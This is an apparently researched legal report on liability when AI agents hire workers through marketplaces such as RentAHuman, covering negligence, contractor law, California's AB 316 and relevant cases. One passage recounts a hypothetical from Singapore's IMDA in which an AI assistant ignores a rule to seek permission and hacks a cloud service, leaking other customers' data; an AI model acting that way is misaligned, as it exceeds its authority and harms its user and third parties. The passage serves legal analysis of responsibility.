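# Who owes a duty of care when an AI agent hires and directs people

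## How AI agents hire people, and what a duty of care is

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and acts towards a goal someone has given it. It can search the web, send messages, fill in forms and make payments. When a goal requires something to be done in the physical world, the agent can pay a person to do it. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for this purpose, has existed since February 2026. In this report, "worker" means the person who does the task, whatever their employment status.

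A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm someone. No legal system treats an AI agent as a person, so an AI agent cannot owe one. Any obligation to protect the worker must therefore fall on the people and companies involved with the agent.

Suppose a company that runs an online directory of local businesses wants to know whether a bakery still operates at its listed address. It tells its AI agent to get a recent photograph of the shop front.

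### One hiring on RentAHuman

An AI agent can operate the marketplace through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A service that supports MCP runs a server that gives any connected agent a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs. The agent picks a tool and sends a request in a set format, and the server carries out the request and returns the result. RentAHuman also has an ordinary programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands through which one program can operate another. Alexander Liteplo, one of RentAHuman's two founders, writes on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator of "turning humans into API's endpoints". An endpoint is the address to which a program sends an API command.

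The company's guide to its MCP server, which appears in Pkg Stats' *RentAHuman MCP Server*, describes the tools an AI agent can use. The agent can open an account by itself with a name and an email address, or request a pairing code that a human operator types into the site. It searches profiles by skill, name and hourly rate. If someone near the bakery looks suitable, it can message them or hire them directly. Otherwise it posts a task, which the site calls a bounty, and accepts one of the people who apply. The guide's sample posting has a title, a description, estimated hours and a price, so whatever the worker learns about the place before setting out has to come from the description or from messages.

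Payment goes through escrow, meaning a third party holds the money until the job is done. When an AI agent with a standard account hires a specific person, it receives a link to a checkout page from the payment company Stripe, where someone must pay before the job goes ahead. Enterprise account holders pay only after confirming that the job is done.

The worker then walks to the bakery, takes the picture and uploads it. Becher (2026) writes in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* that this proof is typically a photograph with a time stamp or location data, and that the AI agent can examine it and release the money. If the hirer does nothing, the worker may still be paid. In one example in the guide, the escrow pays the worker two days after the deadline. A hirer who is unhappy with the work can open a dispute, which freezes the money until a platform administrator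 has looked at the case.

A person on the hiring side may therefore do no more than pay at the checkout, but most hirings so far seem to involve people much more. Liteplo told iProfesional (*La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, 2026) that the people who run or use AI agents usually post the tasks themselves. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), YeckehZaare audited listings from 31 May 2026 and counted 779 real tasks, of which 676 were labelled as requested by a human, 72 were labelled as requested by an agent or bot, and 31 were unclear. Users choose these labels or the platform assigns them, and nobody verifies them, so they are weak evidence about any single listing.

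### How much work there is

In early December 2026 RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, reported more than 787,000 profiles. A profile is free to create and shows only that somebody once filled in a form. In March, by Becher's account, about 590,000 people had signed up and there were about 11,300 tasks. By the company's own count, given by its co-founder Patricia Tani, about 5,500 jobs had been completed, fewer than one for every hundred profiles. The number of tasks may also be overstated, since the site's published total seems to count places for workers rather than separate tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) inferred this from 303 listings in February, of which 37 had the status "completed".

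Other evidence suggests thin demand. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. YeckehZaare collected 981 records in May, including advertisements and similar entries that were later removed, and requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. The sample was neither random nor complete, and a listing may have led to work before it was cancelled. Of the rival markets, Human Pages had one listing and GoHireHumans had none.

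Most of the jobs completed are small. Within weeks of the launch, the typical job was holding a sign in public, according to the technology news site Futurism. In Budapest, the artist Peter Weiler paid someone 70 dollars to spend two hours holding a sign that said an AI had hired them, though Weiler had posted the task himself as an art project. In Porto, someone earned 9 euros for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes, iProfesional reported. About half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's audit (378 of 779) required action in the physical world. The share was 75 per cent among listings labelled agent or bot and 45 per cent among those labelled human. This difference would matter for safety if it held up, but YeckehZaare treats it as a hypothesis, and the 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names.

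AI agents can also hire people without using RentAHuman. Anthropic's *Taskrabbit Booking Assistance* is a connector that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, list the services on the odd-job platform Taskrabbit and generate a booking link. On the marketplace described in OpenTrain's *Human Approvals (Co-Sign)*, an AI agent can request a hire, but a signed-in human must confirm before any money moves. An AI agent can also advertise on a job board as any employer does, and staff may work under one for months, as at Andon Market, the San Francisco shop described in PCWPlus' *Elérkeztünk oda, hogy a mesterséges intelligencia valójában kirúgott egy valódi embert*. An agent with an email account can write directly to a local photographer. An older route, the online small-task market Amazon Mechanical Turk, closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*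 (2026).

### Who stands behind the job

Several parties are involved before the worker leaves home to photograph the bakery. The principal is the person or organisation the AI agent acts for. The developer trains the AI model, and the agent builder turns a model into an AI agent by adding tools, memory and the ability to spend money.

| Party | In the bakery job | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
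| Principal | The directory company | The goal, the budget, and whether anybody reads a posting before it goes out |
| Agent builder | The firm that sold the directory company its AI agent | The tools, the spending limits, any built-in checks |
| Developer | The firm that trained the model | How the model tends to behave when it writes instructions for people |
| Platform | RentAHuman | Who may post, what a listing must contain, payment and complaints |
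| Worker | The person with the camera | Where to stand, and whether to go at all |

One company or person can fill two of these roles. Anthropic trains Claude and also sells it in forms that can use tools. Someone who installs OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and connects it to another company's model has assembled part of the AI agent, and may be both principal and agent builder.

In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for another and to bind them, as an estate agent or a company's buyer may. An AI agent does similar work but cannot be an agent in that sense, because it is not a person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian attorney, concludes that the contract must therefore belong to somebody else, who could be the developer, the company that owns the account or the platform. Usually it will be the principal. The hirer is whoever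 the law treats as having engaged the worker, and most of what follows depends on the hirer's position.

### Negligence, employment and safety statutes

Now suppose the listing told the worker to stand directly opposite the bakery and photograph its whole front. That spot is a narrow traffic island. The worker steps back to widen the view, and a van hits them and breaks their leg.

Negligence is the part of civil law under which an injured person can claim compensation from someone whose carelessness caused the injury. In England, the United States, Australia and other common-law countries, the claimant must establish four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

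Duty concerns whether the defendant had to take care for this claimant at all. In the classic British authority, *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords decided that a manufacturer owed a duty to a woman who drank its ginger beer, even though a friend had bought the bottle and she had no contract with anyone. A worker who cannot tell who they have contracted with may therefore still have a claim. There is a fairly strong case that the directory company owed a duty, because its software sent a particular person to a particular spot beside a road. The case is much harder to make against the developer, which has never heard of the bakery.

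Breach means that the defendant fell below the standard of a reasonable person in the same position. Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. If the instruction creates a one in 100,000 chance of an injury worth 500,000 dollars, P × L is 5 dollars for each worker. Adding the words "take the picture from the pavement" costs almost nothing, so leaving them out is a breach. Judges rarely have such numbers or do the calculation, and English courts weigh the same considerations without the formula.

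To prove factual causation, the worker must show that the accident would not have happened but for the breach. They cannot show this if they would have stepped back into the road whatever the listing said. Legal causation requires the harm to be of a kind that follows closely enough from the carelessness. Damage means actual loss, so if the van stops in time, the worker has no claim in negligence, however bad the instruction was.

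Countries outside the common-law tradition define the elements of liability differently. Under article 1240 of the French Civil Code, for example, a claimant must show fault, damage and a causal link between them, but not a separate duty of care.

How much care the hirer owes depends heavily on whether the worker is an employee or an independent contractor. If the directory company employs a photographer, it must provide a reasonably safe way of doing the job, and it is liable to third parties for the photographer's carelessness at work. In many countries, employees can also claim from insurance or a compensation scheme without proving fault. An independent contractor is hired to produce a result and controls how the work is done. A freelance photographer who chooses the hour, the lens and the place to stand generally bears the risks of those choices, and the hirer's duty is narrower.

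The label in the platform's terms does not settle whether the worker is an employee or an independent contractor, because courts look at how the parties actually dealt with each other, using tests that vary by country. JURIST's commentator argues that AI agents push towards employment because machines specify tasks unusually exactly. This is only partly right, since a hirer can be exacting about the result without controlling how the work is done. Requiring a photo to show the whole front in focus and in daylight describes the result, whereas ordering the worker to stand on the traffic island at eight o'clock and keep sharing their location controls how they work. Ten minutes' work for a stranger also doesn't look much like employment, however detailed the instructions.

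Legislatures also impose statutory safety duties on particular people and organisations, called duty holders. A civil duty protects an individual, who can sue for compensation after an injury. A public authority enforces a statutory safety duty through inspections, orders and prosecutions. It can act before anyone is harmed, and any fine goes to the state. In Great Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires an employer to run its business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, people it does not employ are not exposed to risks. Deciding what is reasonably practicable involves weighing the risk against the cost and trouble of reducing it. If the van stops in time, the photographer has nothing to sue for, but the directory company could in principle have committed an offence. If the photographer is injured, a breach of this general duty does not by itself give them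 a claim for compensation, and they still have to prove negligence.

### What changes when software gives the instructions

Much of this would be the same if a clerk at the directory company had written the listing. But the injured worker could sue the clerk, and the law would attribute the clerk's carelessness to the employer without much argument. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so the worker has to find fault in what some person or company did, such as giving the software a vague goal or letting it post without review.

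JURIST's commentator sees a deeper difficulty, because civil liability depends on what the defendant should have foreseen, and a generative model can produce an instruction that its user "never wrote, never reviewed, and could not have predicted". This objection is weak in the bakery example. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case of 1963, the House of Lords held that a defendant can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if the accident happens in an unexpected way. A company that asks for photographs of shops can foresee that somebody will stand near traffic, whatever instructions its AI agent writes. The objection is stronger where the principal asked only for an accurate directory and had no idea that the AI agent might send anyone anywhere.

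An AI agent also cannot see the site. It relies on maps, old street images and what the worker tells it, and a photograph showing the traffic island arrives only after the worker has stood on it. A person who books a handyman by telephone is also far away. But a human supervisor who visits can notice a trench or an icy step that no one mentioned, while an AI agent can learn of these hazards only if the worker describes the place or sends pictures before starting.

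One posting on RentAHuman can take up to 500 workers, according to the guide on Pkg Stats, and an AI agent can write separate postings for hundreds of shops in the time a clerk needs to write one. A clerk who sends a photographer to a bad spot makes one mistake, but an AI agent that puts "stand directly opposite" into a template can repeat that mistake on 500 streets. On the figures above, the expected loss then rises from 5 dollars to 2,500, while the cost of correcting the template stays the same.

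## Finding the person or company behind the agent

The photographer with the broken leg needs a person or company to sue. The photographer must find out who ran the AI agent, a question of fact, and then show why they should be legally responsible for an instruction that software wrote, a question of law. Lawyers have three main ways to argue that a person or company is responsible. They can treat the AI agent as its user's tool, compare it to an employee or another kind of legal agent, or rely on statutes about contracts made by software.

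### The AI agent as a tool

The simplest view is that whoever uses a tool acts through it. The directory company would then be as responsible for the words "stand directly opposite" as for a letter it printed. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs this way, as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

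Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline tried to avoid liability by calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a liability bill. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

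*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued Comet's maker, Perplexity, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case is pending. On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under that statute, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

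The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, through the user's own computer. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon had argued that the assistant's acts were Perplexity's because the company's servers instructed it how to navigate the site. The judges rejected this argument on the facts before them. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution.

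The ruling is of only limited use to an injured worker. The judges confined it to "access" under the hacking statute and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in tort, the branch of civil law that includes negligence. They also decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, and they sent the case back to the trial court. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, according to the legal information site FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

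The reasoning is also hard to apply to negligence. Lenity has no role in an ordinary claim for compensation. Several parties can be careless about the same accident, so a finding that the user acted would not clear the firm that built the AI agent. Even under the hacking statute, the builder's position may depend on how much it does for its users. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's post, comments there that a provider who crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line" could become the legally relevant actor.

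Calling the AI agent a tool also doesn't prove that the directory company was careless. A driver whose brakes fail without warning was using the car but was not necessarily careless. The photographer must still show what the company did wrong. This is easy if a court treats the listing as the company's own words, because a careful person would not have written them. But the court may instead ask whether the company took care in choosing, instructing and checking its software. The company can then reply that it bought a well-tested product, gave it a sensible goal and had no reason to expect that the listing would involve a traffic island. Air Canada lost on a similar test, but its chatbot had misstated the airline's own fare rules, which the airline could easily have checked.

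### The AI agent as something like an employee

Employers face a stricter rule, called vicarious liability. They are liable for a clerk's carelessness at work even if they trained and supervised the clerk perfectly.

The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin build on the comparison in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, but they argue that AI programs do not have intentions as people do. If those rules still required intent, people could avoid liability by handing the work to software. Ayres and Balkin respond that courts already have objective standards, which do not depend on anyone's state of mind. A court can presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which means liability without fault. Ayres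 and Balkin would apply such standards to the AI program's behaviour and hold the people who design, deploy and use it responsible for the result.

In the bakery case, their approach is to ask whether a reasonable person with the same maps and messages would have sent a photographer to that spot. A reasonable person would not have, so the directory company is liable even though no employee wrote or read the listing. A principal therefore gains no legal advantage by replacing a clerk with software. This is the best available way to handle instructions nobody wrote, and it is attractive because the photographer is no worse off than when a clerk did the job.

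Holding the principal liable for an AI agent, as an employer is for an employee, is still a proposal, and existing agency law fits AI agents badly. A legal agent agrees to act for the principal, owes the principal loyalty and can be sued. An employer's vicarious liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot commit one. Courts would also have to decide how far an AI agent can stray from its task before the principal is no longer liable, as they do with employees who go off on business of their own. People who hire independent contractors are generally not vicariously liable for them, and a principal who rents an AI agent by the month might argue that it is more like a contractor than an employee. The firm that supplies the AI agent can be a legal agent, but that concerns the firm's own liability.

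Practising lawyers seem to find agency law less promising than other routes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and industry between March and May 2026. According to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), the group explored agency law only briefly and gave priority to contract and tort.

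### Contracts made by "electronic agents"

American law had rules for contracts made by software long before today's AI agents. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a person. If the directory company's AI agent accepts a photographer's application to do a job for 40 dollars, the company cannot avoid paying merely because no employee saw the application.

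The Act's drafters based this on the idea of a tool, writing in their official comments that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. They were thinking of programs that could act only within preset instructions. But they foresaw that software might one day act autonomously as well as automatically, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

These rules allow software to make a contract, but the photographer still has to show whose software it was. The federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, protects such a contract only if the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. A contract mainly establishes who promised what. It can identify the directory company as the hirer, but a claim for a broken leg will usually still need proof of carelessness.

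Mistakes raise a harder problem. Suppose the photographer meant to ask for 70 dollars but typed 7, and the AI agent accepted at once. In many common-law systems the photographer could escape the contract if the hirer knew of the mistake, but no human on the hiring side did. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no knowledge of the mistake, and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen an obvious error.

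That program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same result. IMDA leaves open whether the majority's test works for AI agents, which can make choices that no programmer or user considered. The dissenting judge's test would suit the photographer better, although the IMDA group worried that it makes contracts less certain. In the United States, the photographer may not need either test. Section 10 of the Uniform Act can release individuals from an error they made in dealing with an electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, they report it promptly, and they have not benefited from the deal.

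### When nobody foresaw the instruction

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can show that someone else was partly at fault.

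If the bakery were in Los Angeles, the directory company could not defend itself by saying that the AI agent picked the traffic island on its own. It could still argue that the photographer would have stepped into the road anyway, that nobody could have expected an injury of this kind, or that the van driver was mostly to blame.

Under California's AB 316, a company cannot use its AI agent's autonomy itself as a defense, but it can try to prove that the agent did something no reasonable company would have expected. In May 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) quoted an earlier analysis, which predicted that defendants would argue that an AI system had acted unforeseeably and described this as a contention the bill "seeks to foreclose". Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might exclude all evidence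 about the AI system. Amendments in September clarified what defendants may present, and the enacted text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

AB 316 will probably change few results. The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence it bars, that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and the Assembly committee wrote that the bill does not alter the basis for liability. The Assembly committee also accepted that some acts of AI systems will not be traceable to any human design choice. In such a case, the defendant cannot use the barred defence, but the worker must still find someone who was at fault.

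The IMDA group disagreed about how often this will happen. Some members relied on the rule from *Hughes v Lord Advocate* that only the kind of harm must be foreseeable. A company that deploys a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other users' accounts, but it can expect financial loss from bad trades, and on this view that is enough. Others argued that everyone knows AI agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who deploys one has foreseen and accepted the risk. This goes too far because it would make every harm foreseeable, and the group noted that foreseeability remains a problem unless someone can name a type of harm. In the bakery case, the worker can easily name being hit by a vehicle.

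IMDA also describes a hypothetical case in which every party may have been careful. Alice tells her AI assistant to ask permission before any high-impact action. She then asks it to sign her up at midnight for a popular class. The cloud service holding her details is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks into it, causing losses to the service and leaking other customers' data. The group could not settle who should bear those losses.

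In Alice's case, the victims of the leak were strangers, and the group doubted that the assistant's supplier was close enough to them to owe a duty of care. That difficulty largely disappears when an AI agent hires someone, because the worker is a particular person whom the agent chose and instructed. But the problem of blameless parties can still arise. If the directory company had forbidden any job near traffic and tested the restriction, and the AI agent posted the job anyway, the company might well defeat an ordinary negligence claim. It would lose if the court judged the agent's conduct as it would judge a clerk's.

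Members also disagreed about proof. Some thought courts could handle it as they do in other technical disputes. Others thought AI agents posed a unique problem, because a claimant may never learn whether the fault lay in the training, the agent builder's design or the user's prompt. This is less of a problem for a hired worker, because the listing and the messages show what the worker was told. Why the AI agent wrote them will matter more when the principal, the agent builder and the developer argue over who should pay.

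Strict liability would avoid much of this argument, but the group was divided about it too. Supporters wanted victims to be compensated without having to trace a fault through several companies. Opponents feared open-ended liability and thought careful firms would have less reason to stay careful if they paid the same as careless ones. Compromises included limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, capping the amount, or making one company pay first and recover from the others later. The group made no specific policy recommendations. Its members included people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which have an interest in the answer.

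### Could the AI agent owe the duty itself?

O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them the rights of a legal person. Current models can read and reason about statutes written in ordinary language, so nobody would have to translate each rule into code. Developers would design AI agents to serve their principals within the law and to refuse illegal instructions. The proposal focuses on high-stakes uses such as government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

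In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) suggests other duties that people might have. A developer might have to ensure that its AI agent follows the law, a deployer might be strictly liable if the agent does not, and a user might be forbidden to run an illegal agent. Each of these could require new legislation.

A law-following AI agent might refuse to post a job that a safety statute clearly prohibits. The bakery listing is less clear-cut because reasonable care depends on the width of the pavement, the traffic and the time of day, none of which the AI agent can see. Designing AI agents to follow the law would still help if it made them ask about these conditions before posting. But it would not give the photographer anyone to sue, because an AI agent with legal duties still has no money of its own.

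Full legal personhood could in theory solve that problem, as it does for companies. A company is directed by people and can own property, buy insurance and pay damages. Krook rejects personhood for AI agents, mainly because nobody knows how to punish one. A court could shut down a single running copy, but the user could then open another. Shutting down the whole model would also stop many copies that did nothing wrong.

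An injured worker cares more about compensation than punishment, and making AI agents legal persons could make compensation harder to get. A principal might delegate its hiring to an agent that was a separate legal person with no money, and then claim that the agent was liable when someone got hurt. Personhood adds nothing for the worker even if legislators require each agent to carry insurance, because they could require the same insurance from its principal without creating a new kind of person.

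### A cold drink in Barcelona

Krook reproduces a RentAHuman posting in which an AI agent writes on behalf of "my human David". The job is to buy a cold Pepsi and hand it to David at the door of Soho House Barcelona at exactly 19:30 on 13 February 2026. It should take no more than 30 minutes in total. Suppose the worker runs to arrive on time, slips on wet steps and breaks a wrist.

If the worker sues in Spain, EU rules will normally apply Spanish law, because the injury happened there. Article 1902 of the Spanish Civil Code makes people liable for damage they cause through fault or negligence. Article 1903 makes businesses liable for damage their employees cause, but David's AI agent is not an employee, so the worker would have to start by showing that David or someone else was at fault. Four questions help to find the right person.

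If a human operator used a pairing code, that is strong evidence of who owns the account, because it shows that a person deliberately connected the AI agent to the marketplace. An account that the agent opened by itself is much weaker evidence. The marketplace account may also belong to someone other than the customer who pays for the agent. The posting gives only the first name David, so the worker would need the platform's records to identify him.

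A card payment at the checkout usually identifies a person or company. Paying is good evidence of having hired the worker, though the person who paid might have used their employer's card.

**Who benefits?** David gets the Pepsi, but benefit is the weakest of the four clues because a friend might have arranged the delivery as a surprise. David would then have hired no one, and it would be odd to hold him responsible for a deadline he knew nothing about.

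**Who set the goal** matters most for negligence, because it shows what a person did. If David typed "get someone to bring me a cold Pepsi at exactly 19:30", the AI agent followed his instruction and the deadline was his. If he wrote only that he was thirsty, the AI agent decided to involve a stranger and set the exact time, and the case begins to resemble the one where nobody wrote the instruction. The AI agent's logs record who set the goal, and David or the agent builder may hold them.

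If all four answers lead to David, he is the principal and almost certainly the hirer. Whether he was careless is a separate question, and asking for a soft drink at a fixed time is not obviously dangerous.

The answers may also point to different people. Suppose an events company runs an AI agent for its guests, owns the account, pays the workers and has told the agent to get guests whatever they ask for. If a guest named David asks for a Pepsi, the company is probably the hirer, much as a hotel is when its concierge sends someone out for a guest, and David is its customer. The words "my human David" could still make David look like the hirer, because courts in common-law countries usually ask whom a reasonable worker would have thought they were dealing with.

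### The same job from an anonymous account

Suppose the AI agent opened the account with a throwaway email address, and the posting refers to the person behind it only as "my human". That person is as liable as before, but the worker may be unable to find them.

The four questions are now harder to answer. The account leads to an email address, perhaps used through a service that hides the user's location. The payment may still lead to a cardholder, unless the payer used a prepaid card or a shell company's card. The goal may be impossible to trace if the user runs a freely available model on their own computer, since no agent builder then holds an account or a log. The benefit is normally the weakest clue, but it may become the best one when somebody has to be at the door at 19:30 to take the Pepsi. It is less useful when a worker photographs a bakery and uploads the picture, because the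 worker never meets anyone.

Krook concludes that neither an unknown user nor the developer is likely to be held liable under criminal law, which usually requires intent. The worker may then be the only identifiable person, which gives the police a reason to concentrate on them. A civil claim for negligence does not require intent, but the worker still needs someone to sue. In England a court can order a third party involved in a wrong to reveal who committed it. In the United States a claimant can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask the court for a subpoena to the platform or the payment company. The legal fees could easily exceed the value of a claim for a broken wrist.

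A worker who doesn't know who is behind a job is better protected if the go-between is a human than if it is an AI agent. Under American agency law, someone who makes a contract for a principal without identifying that principal is normally a party to the contract too, so the worker can at least sue the go-between for the fee. When the go-between is an AI agent, there is no such person to sue. That leaves the platform and the companies that supplied the software, which are liable only for breaches of their own duties.

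Some researchers want every AI agent to carry an identifier. Krook objects that a user whose AI agent is punished can start another under a new identifier. This is a good objection to using identifiers to punish software, but it is weaker if each identifier is tied to a person whose name somebody has checked. The worker in Barcelona could use such an identifier to find out which David to write to, even if it didn't deter the AI agent.

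## What negligence law asks of whoever hires a contractor

Even if the photographer with the broken leg traces the job to the directory company, the company can argue that the photographer was an independent contractor. This is a strong argument in common-law countries, because a hirer is generally not liable for injuries that arise from an independent contractor's work, whether the injured person is a passer-by, the contractor's employee or the contractor.

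The California Supreme Court gave four reasons for the rule in *Gonzalez v. Mathis* (Groban, 2021). Hirers usually have no right to control how a contractor works. Contractors can add the cost of precautions and insurance to their price. They can obtain workers' compensation, the American insurance that pays for injuries at work regardless of fault. Hirers usually choose contractors for their expertise, so contractors are better placed to do the job safely.

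Workers' compensation also supports a fairness argument for the rule. An American employer with this insurance is normally immune from negligence claims by its employees. If a roofing firm's carelessness causes an employee to fall, the firm pays only what the insurance scheme provides. Without the rule, a homeowner who had done nothing wrong could owe full damages, which is more than the firm that caused the fall would pay.

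### The exceptions in American law

The American Law Institute, whose summary of agency law treats software as a tool, set out the exceptions in its Restatement (Second) of Torts.

Under section 411, a hirer is liable for failing to take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor for work that is risky unless done skilfully. AI agents on RentAHuman often choose people by their GPS coordinates, according to Becher. Choosing this way may be good enough for photographing a bakery but would be careless for a job on a roof.

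Sections 413 and 416 cover inherently dangerous work, which lawyers call work with a "peculiar risk". If the contractor does such work carelessly and hurts someone, the hirer is liable under section 413 if it did not require special precautions, and can be liable under section 416 even if it did. Courts created this doctrine so that an injured neighbour or bystander could claim from the hirer if the contractor had no money.

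Under Section 414's retained control rule, a hirer who hands over a job but keeps control of part of it must exercise that control with reasonable care. If a principal's AI agent lets the photographer choose the camera but dictates where to stand, the principal has kept control of part of the job.

Section 343, which applies to whoever possesses the land, covers hazards that the hirer knows about but the contractor does not. The possessor is liable for a dangerous condition that it knows about, or would discover with reasonable care, if it should expect visitors to miss the danger or fail to protect themselves. Section 343A generally excludes dangers that are known or obvious to the visitor.

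An injured worker may struggle to rely on sections 411 to 416, because they protect "others" and a note in a 1962 draft excluded the contractor's own employees from that word. In *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (Brown, 2002), the California Supreme Court found that the great majority of courts excluded those employees from claims of careless selection. The states that had decided whether employees could bring claims based on retained control were evenly split. North Dakota allowed the claims, while courts in Kentucky, Maryland and Minnesota had rejected them. Utah allowed them only against a hirer who took an active part in how the work was done.

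New Mexico also allowed them, in a case about a plasterer hurt when scaffolding collapsed. The hirer's superintendent had told the subcontractors' employees how, when and where to do their jobs. An AI agent that sends a worker step-by-step instructions does much the same, so it could bring its principal within even Utah's narrower version.

### How California narrowed the exceptions

California protects hirers more than most states do, and its courts have explained their reasoning in unusual detail. In *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), a roofing contractor's employee fell from a ladder while carrying hot tar and sued the property owner. The court decided that the peculiar risk doctrine does not protect a contractor's own employees. It later rejected claims based on careless selection and on a hirer's breach of workplace safety regulations. In *Tverberg v. Fillner Construction* (2010),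 it applied the same rule to a self-employed contractor who fell into a hole dug by another firm, and held that the rule applies whether or not the contractor has insurance.

This leaves an injured contractor with two main arguments in California: retained control and concealed hazards.

*Hooker* limited the retained-control argument. Paul Hooker operated a crane for a firm building an overpass for Caltrans, the state transport department. The overpass was 25 feet wide, and the crane took up 18 feet of it with its stabilising legs extended, so Hooker used to pull the legs in to let other vehicles pass. One day he swung the boom without extending them again, the crane tipped over, and he was killed. Caltrans had the authority to shut down unsafe work, and its senior representative on the site knew what the crane operators were doing.

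Justice Brown held that a hirer is liable only if it exercises its retained control in a way that "affirmatively contributed" to the injury. Hooker's widow lost because Caltrans had merely allowed a dangerous practice to continue. In a companion case, *McKown v. Wal-Mart Stores*, the court held Wal-Mart liable because it had asked a contractor to use Wal-Mart's defective equipment. Later courts have added other examples of affirmative contribution, including directing the contractor's methods, forbidding a necessary precaution by contract, and breaking a promise to deal with a known hazard.

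In *Kinsman v. Unocal* (2005), a contractor's employee had worked among asbestos dust at the defendant's site. The court decided that a landowner can be liable if it knew or should have known of a hidden hazard, the contractor did not know of it and could not reasonably have discovered it, and the landowner gave no warning. A contractor cannot take responsibility for a danger nobody has told them about. The rule applies only to hirers who own or possess the property.

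*Gonzalez v. Mathis* tested how the law treats a hazard that everyone knows about but nobody can work around. Luis Gonzalez, who ran a window-cleaning company, had cleaned the skylight on John Mathis's flat roof since the 1990s. To reach it he walked along a path about 20 inches wide, between a low wall and the unprotected edge. The roof was slippery with loose sand and gravel, and there was nowhere to attach a harness. Gonzalez says he told Mathis's housekeeper and accountant about the roof's condition months before the accident. On 1 August 2012 the housekeeper sent him up to tell his employees to use less water, and on the way back he slipped and fell. He had no workers' compensation insurance.

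An intermediate court would have let a jury decide whether Gonzalez could have protected himself. If he could not, Mathis might have been liable. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to add this exception. Justice Groban wrote that a contractor takes over the task of deciding whether a job can be done safely, including whether to refuse it. Landowners already risked liability under *Hooker* if they interfered with the contractor's precautions, and the new exception would have made them risk it for not interfering too.

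The housekeeper's instruction made no difference either. She told Gonzalez to go onto the roof but left him to decide how to cross it. Groban noted that she had not directed him to walk between the wall and the edge. She did control part of the work when she told him to use less water, but the amount of water had nothing to do with his fall. The distinction between telling a contractor what to do and telling him how to do it safely is probably the most useful part of the judgment for anyone who hires through an AI agent.

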